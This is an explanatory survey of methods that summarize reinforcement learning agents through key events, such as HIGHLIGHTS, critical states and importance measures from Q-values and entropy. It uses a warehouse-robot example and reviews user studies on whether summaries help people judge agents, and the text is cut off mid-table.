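# Explaining reinforcement learning agents by the key events in their runs

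## What does it mean to explain an agent by its key events?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs, called agents, by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Such agents play video games, steer cars through simulated traffic and control robots. Training usually produces a large neural network, and a person can learn very little about what the agent will do by inspecting the network's numbers.

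A person can learn more by watching the agent at work, but this takes a long time. Methods based on key events shorten it by picking a few moments or short stretches from hours of recorded behaviour. From these key events, a person can learn how the agent behaves in general.

### A robot, a junction and a staircase

Suppose a robot in a warehouse carries parcels from the shelves to a packing bench. Its state at each time step includes its position and heading, whether it holds a parcel, and where the nearest people and trolleys are. It then takes an action, such as going forward, turning left or right, backing up or waiting. The environment moves to a new state, partly by chance (someone may step into the aisle), and the robot receives a reward. It earns 100 points for a delivery, loses 0.1 for every step to discourage delay, and loses 500 for falling down a staircase that opens off one of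 the junctions. A run, which many papers call an episode, is one trip, ending either at the bench or at the bottom of the stairs. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Researchers call the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together a Markov decision process.

Rewards are a poor guide to which actions matter. At the junction, the left turn leads to the bench, 20 steps away, and the right turn leads over the edge of the stairs. The robot loses 0.1 points for turning left, the same as for a step along an empty aisle, and gets the 100 points only when it reaches the bench. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, say this delay helps make such agents hard to explain, because an important action may carry no positive reward of its own.

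Q-values deal with the delay. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward to expect from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the reward for taking action a in state s, r₂ the reward for the next step, and so on. E stands for the average over everything that chance might do, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ set to 1 and no interference from chance, the warehouse gives these numbers:

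| Where the robot is | Best action | Waiting one step | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle, 200 steps from the bench | forward: 80 | 79.9 | back: 79.8 |
| Junction, 20 steps from the bench | left: 98 | 97.9 | right: −500 |

A state also has a value, which is the total reward to expect from that state onwards under the policy. For a robot that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the state's value is the highest Q-value in its row, so 80 in the aisle and 98 at the junction. These two values are fairly close, but the gap between the best and worst actions is 598 points at the junction and only 0.2 in the aisle.

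In practice, agents are not given these numbers. Many learn estimates of them from experience, and the estimates can be wrong, particularly early in training.

### One decision or the whole policy

If a warehouse manager asks why the robot turned left at a particular point, the answer is a local explanation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses reward decomposition as its example of this kind of explanation. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward and chooses its action based on their sum. For the left turn, the Q-values would be 100 for the delivery and −2 for the time taken. For the right turn, the only Q-value would be −500 for falling down the staircase. The manager can see that the staircase accounts for 500 of the 598 points between the two turns.

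But the manager may care much more about how the robot behaves in general, which calls for a global explanation. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) illustrates the difference with a medical agent. A local explanation gives the reasons for prescribing one drug to one patient, while a global summary shows a range of patients and the treatment the agent would assign to each.

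Each kind of explanation leaves out information that the other provides. Huber, Weitz and colleagues point out in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* that a local explanation gives a user no information about behaviour in other contexts, while a demonstration of many situations does not show what information the agent used in any one of them. Even a flawless account of the left turn at the staircase, for example, is little help to a manager who needs to know what happens when a trolley blocks the aisle. Huber, Weitz and colleagues also note that anyone running an experiment on local explanations has to choose which states to explain, and that this choice is already a global decision, usually an unstated one.

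Picking out key events is one of several ways to give a global explanation of an agent. In *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Amitai and Amir (2024) distinguish readable representations of the policy or its environment, demonstrations of the policy in action, and sets of logical rules. Fewer works use demonstrations. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted 88 works that make the policy itself readable, for instance as a decision tree, 13 that summarize it by sequences of behaviour, and 8 that summarize it by single critical states, which have a large effect on how the agent behaves.

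A readable tree that imitates a neural network covers every state, but it is a second policy and may choose different actions from the original. A clip from a real run shows what the agent actually did, though only a very small part of it.

### Why watching everything fails

Suppose the robot makes 40 trips a day of about 300 steps each, or 12,000 steps in total. At one step per second, a day's recording lasts 3 hours and 20 minutes, and nearly all of it shows the robot rolling down an aisle.

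*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives two reasons why showing people past runs is a bad way to convey an agent's behaviour. Much of what the agent meets is uninteresting, such as when a self-driving car is stuck in traffic for an hour, and people watching a long recording may give up early or stop paying attention, and so miss the moments that matter. If someone steps into the robot's path beside the staircase once in the day, a manager watching the whole recording could miss those few seconds. The paper compares its remedy, a summary of the agent's behaviour, to the highlight reels that sports scouts prepare. Scouting videos tend to show only successes, but a summary of an agent should show what it does in the situations of interest whether or not it does well.

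They then turn this into a formal problem. The starting material is a set of recorded runs. From these, choose a set T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩ of k trajectories, where each trajectory consists of l consecutive states together with the action that the agent took in each:

⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩.

The budget, k, caps the time and mental effort a viewer has to spend. In their experiments, Amir and Amir set k to 5 and l to 40, which for the warehouse would mean 200 steps, or 3 minutes and 20 seconds of the day. The result is a policy summary, a small set of key events meant to convey the whole policy.

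This problem statement fixes the size of the summary but doesn't define how to measure its quality. Septon and colleagues describe the goal as finding the subset that best describes the policy, and methods disagree mostly about how to measure "best". The budget is also optional. Amir and colleagues allow for the reverse formulation, finding the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering the range of possible states. A fixed budget limits the viewer's time but doesn't guarantee coverage, while a summary that guarantees coverage could be long for a complicated agent.

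The explanation is also limited to what happened in the recorded runs, whatever rule is used to select clips. If nobody left a trolley in the corridor that day, no clip will show how the robot copes with one. A simulator, which Amir and colleagues assume is available in their version of the problem, can generate more runs, but still nowhere near all the states that an agent could meet.

### Three choices in every method

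Any summary method has to decide what counts as an event, how to score events, and how to assemble a set of them. These are separate decisions, and each can fail on its own, though papers often present them as one algorithm.

Take the event. It might be a single state, a clip around that state, or a whole stretch such as the approach to the bench. Amir and Amir prefer clips because an action without context may mean little; one second of a self-driving car reveals almost nothing. A still picture of the robot at the junction would likewise leave out whether it slowed down on the way there. Context uses up viewing time, however. The same 200 steps could hold five clips of 40 steps or twenty clips of 10. (Where several agents act at once, someone must also decide whose actions belong to the event.)

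The score is a number used to rank the candidates. One family of scores measures state importance, which is how much depends on the action taken in a state, and the junction ranks much higher than the aisle on this measure. Sequeira and Gervasio analyse other properties, including how often the agent visits a state and how certain it is of its action there. The aisle ranks highest by visit frequency. Both rankings are valid, since a manager who wants to know what the robot does all day needs to see the aisle, while one who worries about accidents needs to see the junction.

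The next step is to choose a set of clips. Forty runs of 300 steps contain 10,440 places where a 40-step clip could start, so there are roughly 10¹⁸ ways to choose five. That is too many to compare, which is a good reason to score clips one at a time and build the set from the scores. But the robot passes the staircase on every trip, so a method that simply takes the five highest scores may show the same left turn five times. Some methods therefore penalize similarity between clips. Others combine scoring and assembly into a single calculation by judging the set as a whole, for example by how accurately a learning algorithm could reconstruct the policy from those clips alone.

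### What the viewer has to supply

Sequeira and Gervasio note that the visual summaries their method generates are not explanations, and elsewhere in the paper they call such summaries only a means of explaining. The summaries let a user interpret the agent's behaviour by observing relevant interactions. This caveat applies well beyond their method.

A clip contains no general statement about the policy, so the viewer has to infer one, and the clips may fit several. Someone who has watched the robot turn left at the staircase five times could conclude that it avoids stairs, that it always turns left at junctions, or that it takes the shortest way to the bench and would roll straight past an open stairwell if the bench lay on the other side. All three rules match every clip. One clip of the robot coming from the opposite direction, with the stairs now on its left, would do more to distinguish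 these rules than ten more clips of the same approach.

How people infer an agent's policy from a summary of clips is uncertain. Amir and colleagues describe two possibilities and model them on existing learning techniques. A viewer might work out the agent's goal and then predict what it would do to reach it, as inverse reinforcement learning does when it infers a reward function from behaviour. Or a viewer might learn a direct link from situations to actions, as in imitation learning. The difference matters when building a summary, because Amir and colleagues report that clips selected on one of these assumptions often give poor reconstructions of the policy when the learner works by the other.

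Selecting clips can also distort a viewer's sense of how often events occur. A three-minute summary that shows only staircases suggests that the robot is in constant danger, although it spends only a few seconds of each trip on them. Amir and Amir recommend that a summary convey how likely the agent is to encounter the states it shows, so that people do not give single events too much or too little weight. Such distortions affect an explanation's fidelity, the degree to which it matches what really drives the agent. Each clip accurately shows what the agent did, but the choice of clips and the rule that the viewer infers from them can introduce errors.

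### From teaching agents to informing people

Many of these summaries use the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value in a state, a measure that began as a tool for teaching machines. Clouse (1996) introduced it in the doctoral thesis *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* as a rough indicator of how confident a learning agent was.

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) used the gap for a different purpose. They had a trained agent teach a beginner by suggesting actions, but only a limited number of times, partly because they hoped eventually to teach human students, who have limited patience. They observed that at some moments in a game any move will do, while at others a single move can win or lose. Their teacher could save its advice for states in which the gap passed a set threshold. They computed the gap from the trained teacher's Q-values instead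 of the student's half-learned ones, so it measured how much the choice of action mattered rather than how confident the student was. Over a typical game of Pac-Man, the gap stayed low for long stretches and peaked at intervals. In their experiments the same amount of advice had different effects on learning depending on when the student received it.

Soon after, *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) considered a human teacher and looked for ways to reduce the attention that teaching demands. The roles can easily be reversed, so that the person learns about the agent from its important moments.

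In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) named summarizing an agent's behaviour as a research challenge. They argued that most earlier work justified single decisions after the fact. A user who must choose between agents, work alongside one or decide how much freedom to give it needs a description of its likely behaviour beforehand. Their framework has three parts, and they expanded it the following year. The first part, state extraction, finds the situations worth showing, and most research on key events belongs here. The second, state representation, translates those situations into terms a person can use. For example, a search-and-rescue robot may store raw sensor readings, while its operator wants a map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. The third is an interface through which users can steer the summary or ask about situations it left out.

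For extraction, the 2019 version proposes several criteria besides importance. A summary might cover varied situations, include likely ones, or, for a user choosing between two agents, concentrate on states where the agents would act differently. It might also use the situations that people treat as distinct when they program their own strategies for the task. The proposed tests of a summary include whether viewers can predict the agent's actions in situations they have not seen, whether they can tell which of several agents performs better, and whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

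Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, published in the same year as the original challenge, uses the simplest of these options. It uses the same gap that Torrey and Taylor had used for teaching, computed with the same formula.

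## How can the agent's own value estimates pick out key moments?

HIGHLIGHTS looks for states in which a wrong action would have serious consequences. Amir and Amir illustrate this with a car journey. The choice of turn in a city matters little if the next turn would get the car to its destination at about the same time, but missing a highway exit can cause a long delay.

The importance of a state s is the range of its Q-values:

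I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Other researchers use the same Q-values but compare the best action with something other than the worst action, which can reverse the ranking of states.

### Four ways to score a state

Huber and colleagues subtract the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. Their score is what the agent would lose by taking its next-best option.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one. They call a state critical if acting at random there would turn out much worse than acting optimally. The set of critical states is then

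{ s : maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t },

where |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold that the designer chooses.

The same paper gives a definition that needs no Q-values, only the probability π(a|s) with which the policy takes action a in state s. The entropy of these probabilities,

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it picks all actions equally often. A state is critical if its entropy falls below a threshold, which means that the agent strongly prefers one action or a small group of them.

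Two places in the warehouse show how these measures differ. The robot has four actions in each, with its value estimates in parentheses, on a smaller scale than before. Beside the staircase, it can safely go forward (10), turn left (9) or wait (9), but turning right takes it over the edge (−10). At a one-way door that is about to close, going forward (10) leads straight to the bench, while each of the other three actions (2) means going the long way round.

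| Measure | Staircase: 10, 9, 9, −10 | One-way door: 10, 2, 2, 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 20 | 8 | staircase |
| Best minus second best | 1 | 8 | door |
| Best minus average | 5.5 | 6 | door |

The range ranks the staircase first because the worst possible outcome is worse there. The clip shows viewers where the robot could come to harm and that it stays clear of the edge. But it doesn't show a difficult decision, since three of the four actions are fine.

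Subtracting the second-best value from the best picks out the door, where only one action works. The viewer sees that the robot has learned the one right move. But this measure doesn't reflect how bad the worst outcome is. The staircase would still score 1 even if falling down it lost the robot 1,000 points.

The average lies between these two, and here it produces nearly a tie. If the fall were worth −13 instead of −10, the staircase would score 6.25 and move ahead of the door. This measure is highest where a robot acting at random would lose the most, so it depends on both the size of a possible disaster and the share of actions that lead to it.

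Entropy depends on both the Q-values and how the robot turns them into probabilities. Suppose it picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where a small α makes it strongly favour the best action. With α at 1, the entropy is 0.98 at the staircase and 0.01 at the door. The robot never turns right at the stairs but varies freely among the three safe actions, so only the door looks critical. With α at 10, the entropies are 1.23 and 1.31, which makes the staircase slightly more critical than the door. The robot would also drive over the edge almost 5% of the time at this setting. The Q-values are the same in both cases, so the ranking changes only because the robot acts more randomly.

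VIPER, a method that trains decision trees to imitate a neural network, uses a measure similar to the range. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, report that VIPER samples training states according to their value minus their lowest Q-value. For an agent that always takes its best action, this difference equals the range.

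Milani and colleagues also note that importance measures tend to highlight extreme behaviour, meaning states in which the agent risks doing very badly compared with its best action. They consider this useful where the stakes are high but unhelpful for understanding how separate behaviours fit together. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from Pac-Man, in which the range selected states with Pac-Man right beside food or close to a ghost. An action succeeds or fails in these states, but the paper notes that they are not necessarily the ones an agent should aim for on its way to a goal.

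### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in a simulator and builds the summary as it goes. It keeps a priority queue, which holds the chosen clips and gives up the least important one when a better candidate comes along. It also keeps a list of the most recent states and actions, as long as one clip. In the published experiments, the algorithm ran 50 simulations and kept 5 clips of 40 states each. At every step it does the following:

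1. It adds the latest state and action to the recent list and drops the oldest if the list already holds 40.
2. It computes the importance of the latest state.
3. It gives the state a place in the queue if there is room, or if the state scores higher than the least important clip already there, which then drops out.
4. Ten steps after choosing a state, it copies the recent list into the clip. A clip therefore contains 29 states leading up to the key state, the key state itself and 10 states after it.
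5. It ignores all other candidates until 50 steps after the chosen state, so that clips do not overlap.

Suppose that every trip in the warehouse passes the door (score 8) at step 100 and the staircase (score 20) at step 280, and that every other state is open aisle with a score of 0.2. On the first trip the queue has room, so the algorithm accepts the states at steps 1, 51, 101, 151 and 201, all of them aisle. It misses the door because the waiting period that began at step 51 has one step left at step 100. The staircase then replaces one of the aisle clips. The algorithm adds the door on the second and third trips, but more staircase clips later replace both copies. After five trips, all five clips show the staircase.

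This example shows two weaknesses. One is repetition, which Amir and Amir address with a second version of the algorithm. The other is that the algorithm cannot look ahead, so a fairly unimportant state can block a much more important one that follows within 50 steps. This matters little for events that happen on every trip, because the robot will soon be back at the door. But if a person steps out beside the stairs only once in 50 simulations, the algorithm may not get another chance to include that event.

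Amir and Amir chose to process states as they arrive because this takes less time and memory and lets the algorithm run during the agent's own training without additional overhead. They note that the algorithm would be easy to adapt to recorded runs.

### Avoiding five copies of the same clip

The second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes which clip a new state's clip can replace. It finds the state in the summary that is most similar to the new one, and replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important. Finding the most similar state requires a measure of distance between states. If each state is described by a list of numbers, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the lists will do.

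In the warehouse, the first staircase clip again replaces an aisle clip, presumably the one recorded nearest to it. On the second trip, the door clip replaces another aisle clip in the same way. When the robot returns to the staircase, the most similar clip in the summary is the earlier staircase clip. The new clip is no more important, so the summary stays the same. The finished summary contains one staircase clip, one door clip and three aisle clips.

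The viewer now sees the door, which the basic algorithm had pushed out. But the three aisle clips also stay, because a new state can replace only the clip most similar to it. Suppose the robot meets a trolley at the top of the stairs, and this state scores 19. The most similar clip is the staircase, which scores 20, so the algorithm rejects the trolley even though the three aisle clips score only 0.2. Selecting for diversity therefore keeps some unimportant moments just because they are different, along with unusual moments that matter somewhat less.

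An offline version avoids some of these problems. Huber and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of play for each agent, sorted the states by importance, and added them to the summary in order, skipping any that were too close to a clip already chosen. They measured the distances between 1,000 randomly picked states and set the cut-off at the 3rd percentile, which they found by inspection left no obvious duplicates. Because the whole recording is available, a less important state can no longer keep a more important one out of the summary just by coming first. In the warehouse, the staircase and the door would both be added before any aisle, and the trolley would be included too if it were different enough from the staircase.

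The result also depends on the measure of similarity. Huber and colleagues compared the raw pixels of the last four game frames, so two frames count as similar if they look alike. Huang and colleagues instead compared the numbers in the last hidden layer of the policy's network, which encode a state using features the network has learned. They recorded 10,000 steps, took the most critical 10%, sorted those into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. This guarantees some variety in the situations shown, but it includes a state from every cluster, even if nine of the ten clusters matter much less than the other one.

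Researchers still often compare new methods with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, though its settings vary. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used it for agents that find a key and unlock a door in a small grid. They drew 20 highlights from 300 runs, with a context length of 5. Clips of 40 steps would have been too long, because their best agent finished a run in about 20 steps on average.

### Adding an action can change the ranking

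Amir and Amir warned that the range might not make sense where an agent has many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. Huber and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved from a simple Pac-Man with four actions to the Atari version with nine. The extra actions include diagonals, and in many positions "left" and "up-left" do the same thing. Two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action learns little about its value, so its estimate for that action may be arbitrarily low, and the lowest Q-value then carries no information. They suggest this is why the range worked poorly, so they used the second-best action in place of the worst.

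A fifth action in the warehouse shows how each measure can go wrong:

| State | Q-values | Range | Best minus second best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Door, with a second way to go forward | 10, 10, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Open aisle | 10, 9.9, 9.9, 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Open aisle, with an action the robot never tried | 10, 9.9, 9.9, 9.8, −50 | 60 | 0.1 | 12.1 |

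When importance is measured by the range, a single meaningless estimate makes the aisle look three times as important as the staircase. It also distorts the average, but not the gap to second best. However, a duplicate of the best action reduces that gap to zero, even though going the wrong way at the door is as harmful as before. Huber and colleagues gave up the range because of overlapping diagonals, but these should also cause trouble for the gap to second best, which replaced it, wherever the duplicated action is the best one. Merging actions that have the same effect would help, but someone would have to know which ones they are, and this can change from state to state.

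Averaging also understates the danger of a single bad action when there are many actions. Huang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car whose steering could take any value between −1 and 1, which they divided into 200 actions to compute the average. If one of those actions led to a loss of 20 points and the rest were equally good, the state would score only 0.1. Neighbouring steering angles usually have similar results, so a dangerous turn would take up many of the 200 actions and the problem would be less severe.

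Amir and Amir suggested two possible replacements for the range: the variance of the Q-values, or a measure based on regret, which is the loss from not taking the best action. In the original example, the variance is about 70 at the staircase and 12 at the door, so it ranks them the same way as the range does. Using the variance would not solve the problem of untried actions, since the estimate of −50 would give the aisle a variance of about 574, much higher than at the staircase.

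Researchers choose a measure to suit the environment. Septon and colleagues used the range for a driving task with five clearly different actions (left lane, right lane, faster, slower and idle), and the gap between the best and second-best values for Atari Pac-Man. *I Don't Think So* (2021), which compares two agents by showing where they disagree, also used the second-best gap for its HIGHLIGHTS baseline. Adapting the measure is sensible, but two summaries made with "HIGHLIGHTS" may therefore use different definitions of importance.

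### What a badly trained agent leaves out

All these scores depend on the agent's own estimates. Suppose a robot has had little training and has never fallen down the stairs. It might value the right turn at 9, like the harmless actions, and the staircase would then score 1 instead of 20. The summary would leave out the staircase, where the manager most needs to see what the robot does.

Amir and Amir were aware of this. They noted that different agents may find different states important, and that a poor agent may fail to recognise the ones people care about. They offered it as one possible reason why participants in their experiments preferred HIGHLIGHTS clearly only for the best-trained of three agents. (A simpler explanation, which they also gave, is that the weaker agents had fewer skills to show.)

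They proposed not relying on a single agent's judgment, for example by combining the importance scores of several agents. Torrey and Taylor had done something similar for teaching, using the trained teacher's Q-values instead of the student's. Another agent could flag the staircase even if the robot's own Q-values didn't mark it as important. But that agent has to be a better judge of importance than the robot, and agents trained with different rewards have Q-values on different scales, so their scores can't simply be added up.

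Huang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They want to show people which states a policy treats as critical, because its mistakes are informative. If a self-driving car treats an empty crosswalk as a critical reason to stop, a passenger can see the mistake. If its critical states include people on crosswalks but not people crossing elsewhere, the passenger knows when to be ready to take over. Huang and colleagues compared two policies in a driving simulator. Two of the states they showed for the less-trained policy were not really critical, while all those for the better policy looked reasonable. The policies had similar crash rates, one per 640 steps and one per 700, so someone comparing only those rates would have learned little about the difference.

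This makes the agent's estimates worth showing even if they are wrong, but the viewer has to do much more. The viewer needs some knowledge of the task to spot a state that shouldn't be in the summary. Noticing a missing state is harder, because the viewer must work out from a few examples what else the agent would have counted as critical. Huang and colleagues call this burden the main drawback of their approach. If a summary has only five clips and none shows a staircase, a manager can't tell whether the robot fails to recognize the danger or the staircase was left out for lack of room.

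### Agents without Q-values

Some training methods learn action probabilities directly and never produce Q-values, while others learn only the value of each state. When state values are available, Huang and colleagues suggest estimating the Q-values by simulating one step with each action and looking up the value of the next state. This requires a simulator, or at least a model that predicts the next state.

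If there are only probabilities, entropy is the obvious choice. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses it for this reason, scoring the starting states of its examples by negative entropy so that a high score marks a critical state. (The formula it prints is for the entropy itself, so anyone reusing it should flip the sign.)

Entropy works only if the agent's randomness means something. Ordinary training rewards an agent for its results alone, and it may end up taking the same action every time in a given state, even if the alternatives are just as good. Every state then has an entropy near zero and looks critical. Huang and colleagues avoid this with maximum-entropy training, in which the agent maximizes

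E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + αH(sₜ))],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and α sets how much the agent values randomness compared with reward. Such an agent acts randomly where the choice makes little difference and deliberately where it matters. The same policy trained without the entropy term might give no usable ranking at all.

Even with this training, they found the Q-value version more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of its environment to appear more random than it is. For instance, if a simulator caps steering commands, a policy can vary its commands widely above the cap while the car turns equally sharply each time. The policy's entropy is then high even though the car's behaviour is fixed.

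Measures that compare a list of Q-values are hard to apply to continuous actions, such as steering angles. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) notes that the earlier summary methods it reviews depend on a discrete set of actions, and proposes a divergence-based measure for comparing two agents. Later methods don't use value estimates and instead learn which steps matter from the outcomes of runs.

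### Checking the estimates against what happens

A direct test of an importance score is to make the agent act at random in a state and measure how much reward it loses. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents playing two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. They define the true criticality of a moment as the expected drop in total discounted reward if the agent takes random actions for n steps before resuming its usual behavior. If n = 1, the agent always takes its highest-valued action, and its Q-values are accurate, true criticality equals the best Q-value minus the average, which is the measure Huang and colleagues use.

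To estimate the drop in reward, they run a game up to the chosen moment and save it. They let the agent play on normally, then return to the saved point many times, each time with different random actions, and average the difference in reward. For agents trained with APE-X, they compare the results with the range of the Q-values. For agents trained with A3C, which supplies action probabilities, they compare them with the difference between the largest and smallest log probabilities.

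Grushin and colleagues describe the relationship between the scores and true criticality as noisy and weak. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, many moments with the highest scores had a true criticality of about zero, measured by replacing up to four actions. In contrast, the A3C agent's network in Pong seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations, even though the agent won by close to the maximum margin of 21 points. An agent can evidently play well with inaccurate scores, because it can choose the right action without accurately estimating how much worse the others would be.

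In a summary, a false alarm wastes one of five clips, but the viewer may notice that little was at stake. A missed critical state never appears, so the viewer can't notice it. Grushin and colleagues point out that earlier tests concentrated on high-scoring moments and so tended not to catch misses. Their own tests sampled moments across the whole range of scores.

Their remedy converts the raw score into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before its expected loss passes a limit set by the user. They collect 1,000 pairs of scores and measured losses for each agent, then use them to find, for a given score, a bound that the loss should stay under about 95% of the time. In Beamrider, with a limit of one point, the A3C agent had an average margin of 9.2 actions over a whole game but only 2.5 one step before it was destroyed. The margins are easier to interpret than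 Q-values, and they allow for the possibility that a low score is wrong. If the score misses too many critical moments, however, the margins become so small that safe situations look dangerous. The method also needs an environment that researchers can rerun many times, which is easy for an Atari game and much harder for a robot in a warehouse.

Measuring how much the agent would lose by acting randomly can also miss key moments. If the robot is about to drive itself down the stairs, random actions can hardly make things worse and may even save it, so the true criticality is low at the moment of the mistake. Grushin and colleagues found that the agent's own score is typically still high at such moments, because the agent has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. In Beamrider, the score just before the end was among the highest 5% in 47% of the A3C agent's losses and 22%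 of the APE-X agent's.

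## Do clips of high-stakes moments help people judge an agent?

People might learn from clips even if the score used to pick them is noisy, so researchers also test summaries on viewers. In one common test, people choose between agents whose quality the researchers already know.

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS in this way. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 runs, and the agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants recruited online read the rules and passed a quiz. They then watched summaries of two agents, with the scores hidden, and picked the one they wanted to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents.

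In the first experiment, 40 people each made nine choices, comparing every pair of agents using three kinds of summary. The first kind came from HIGHLIGHTS, and the second used random clips from the agent's runs. The third used the agent's first clips, as if the viewer had watched from the start until time ran out. A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced this third kind with summaries from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version that avoids similar clips.

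The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the odds ratio divides the odds for one kind of summary by the odds for another. The last column below converts each ratio into a percentage of correct choices, assuming for illustration that viewers of the comparison summary were right half the time.

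| Experiment | Summaries compared | Odds ratio | Correct choices, if the comparison summary gave 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS with first clips | 12.09 | 92% |
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS with random clips | 2.38 | 70% |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS with random clips | 3.06 | 75% |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with random clips | 5.15 | 84% |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 4.2 | 81% |

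In experiment 1, the advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the choice between the 400-run and 2,000-run agents. In experiment 2, it was significant for all three pairs. Avoiding similar clips helped only with the hardest choice, between the two weakest agents. Viewers often explained this choice by citing a clip of a ghost catching the 200-run agent, or clips of the 400-run agent eating ghosts. The ratio of 4.2 may somewhat overstate the benefit, because people using the basic summaries did worse on this pair than people using them in experiment 1. The difference remained significant when Amir and Amir combined the basic summaries' results from both experiments.

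### Why the opening of a game misled people

The first clips hurt viewers' judgment most when they compared the 200-run and 2,000-run agents, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir think this was because the better agent took more risks early in the game. Many viewers thought it was reckless, and one predicted that its risky turns would make it die before its rival. The clips showed the agent's real behavior, but they didn't show that it could survive those risks.

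Viewers also looked at how much of the board an agent had cleared, which gave them a clue to the hidden score. Clips from the start of a game offer little of this information, so some of HIGHLIGHTS' large advantage over first clips may come from showing later parts of the game rather than from choosing important moments. Random clips are the fairer comparison because they come from all stages of a game. HIGHLIGHTS still helped viewers more than random clips did, but by a much smaller margin.

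### Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy

Participants also rated their confidence in each choice. In experiment 1, they chose between the 400-run and 2,000-run agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Experiment 2 also found that people were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and again found no difference in confidence. On the easiest pair, however, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did, but not significantly more accurate.

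Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out. If so, asking a warehouse manager "Are you sure?" after five clips of a robot would be a poor test of whether the manager understands it.

### When would people take over?

Someone who supervises a robot needs to know when to step in, which is harder than picking the better of two agents. Huang and colleagues studied this with Pong, a game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. To learn how people react to particular errors, they built sets of critical states by hand instead of taking them from a trained policy.

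The 72 participants were in six groups. One group saw a correct set of critical states, and another saw a set with one missing. Two groups saw sets that included a state that wasn't critical, a mild case for one group and a clear case for the other. A fifth group saw the policy take the wrong action in a critical state. The last group saw no states and learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. Everyone then looked at six game positions, two of them critical, and decided whether they would take control in each.

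A visible mistake had by far the strongest effect. People who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help. A missing critical state did not significantly change any of these ratings. People who saw sets with a missing or unnecessary state tended to take control more often in the two critical positions, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 11% of the time by chance alone). Each group had only about 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

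Almost half of the people who had seen the correct set would still have taken control in the critical positions, even though the policy had acted correctly in similar ones. If people react this way to summaries in general, a clip of the robot heading for the stairs would alarm a manager, but a summary without one might not.

Huang and colleagues then tested real critical states from the two driving policies described earlier, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. Each of sixty people saw critical states, random states or one minute of continuous driving. Only those who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one.

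Seeing critical states helped people tell the policies apart, but the group that saw them also took control from both policies less often than the other groups did. This extra trust was partly misplaced, because the worse policy failed in at least two of the seven critical situations in the test.

### Does it help to explain the clips?

A clip shows what an agent did but not why, so several studies have added local explanations. Huber and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's action. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned the game's normal points, one earned points only for power pills (which let Pac-Man eat ghosts), and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

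In one study, 133 people in four groups watched either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps. Participants named up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and gained or lost marks for each one. They then chose the better player from each pair of agents, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
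|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score for naming objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
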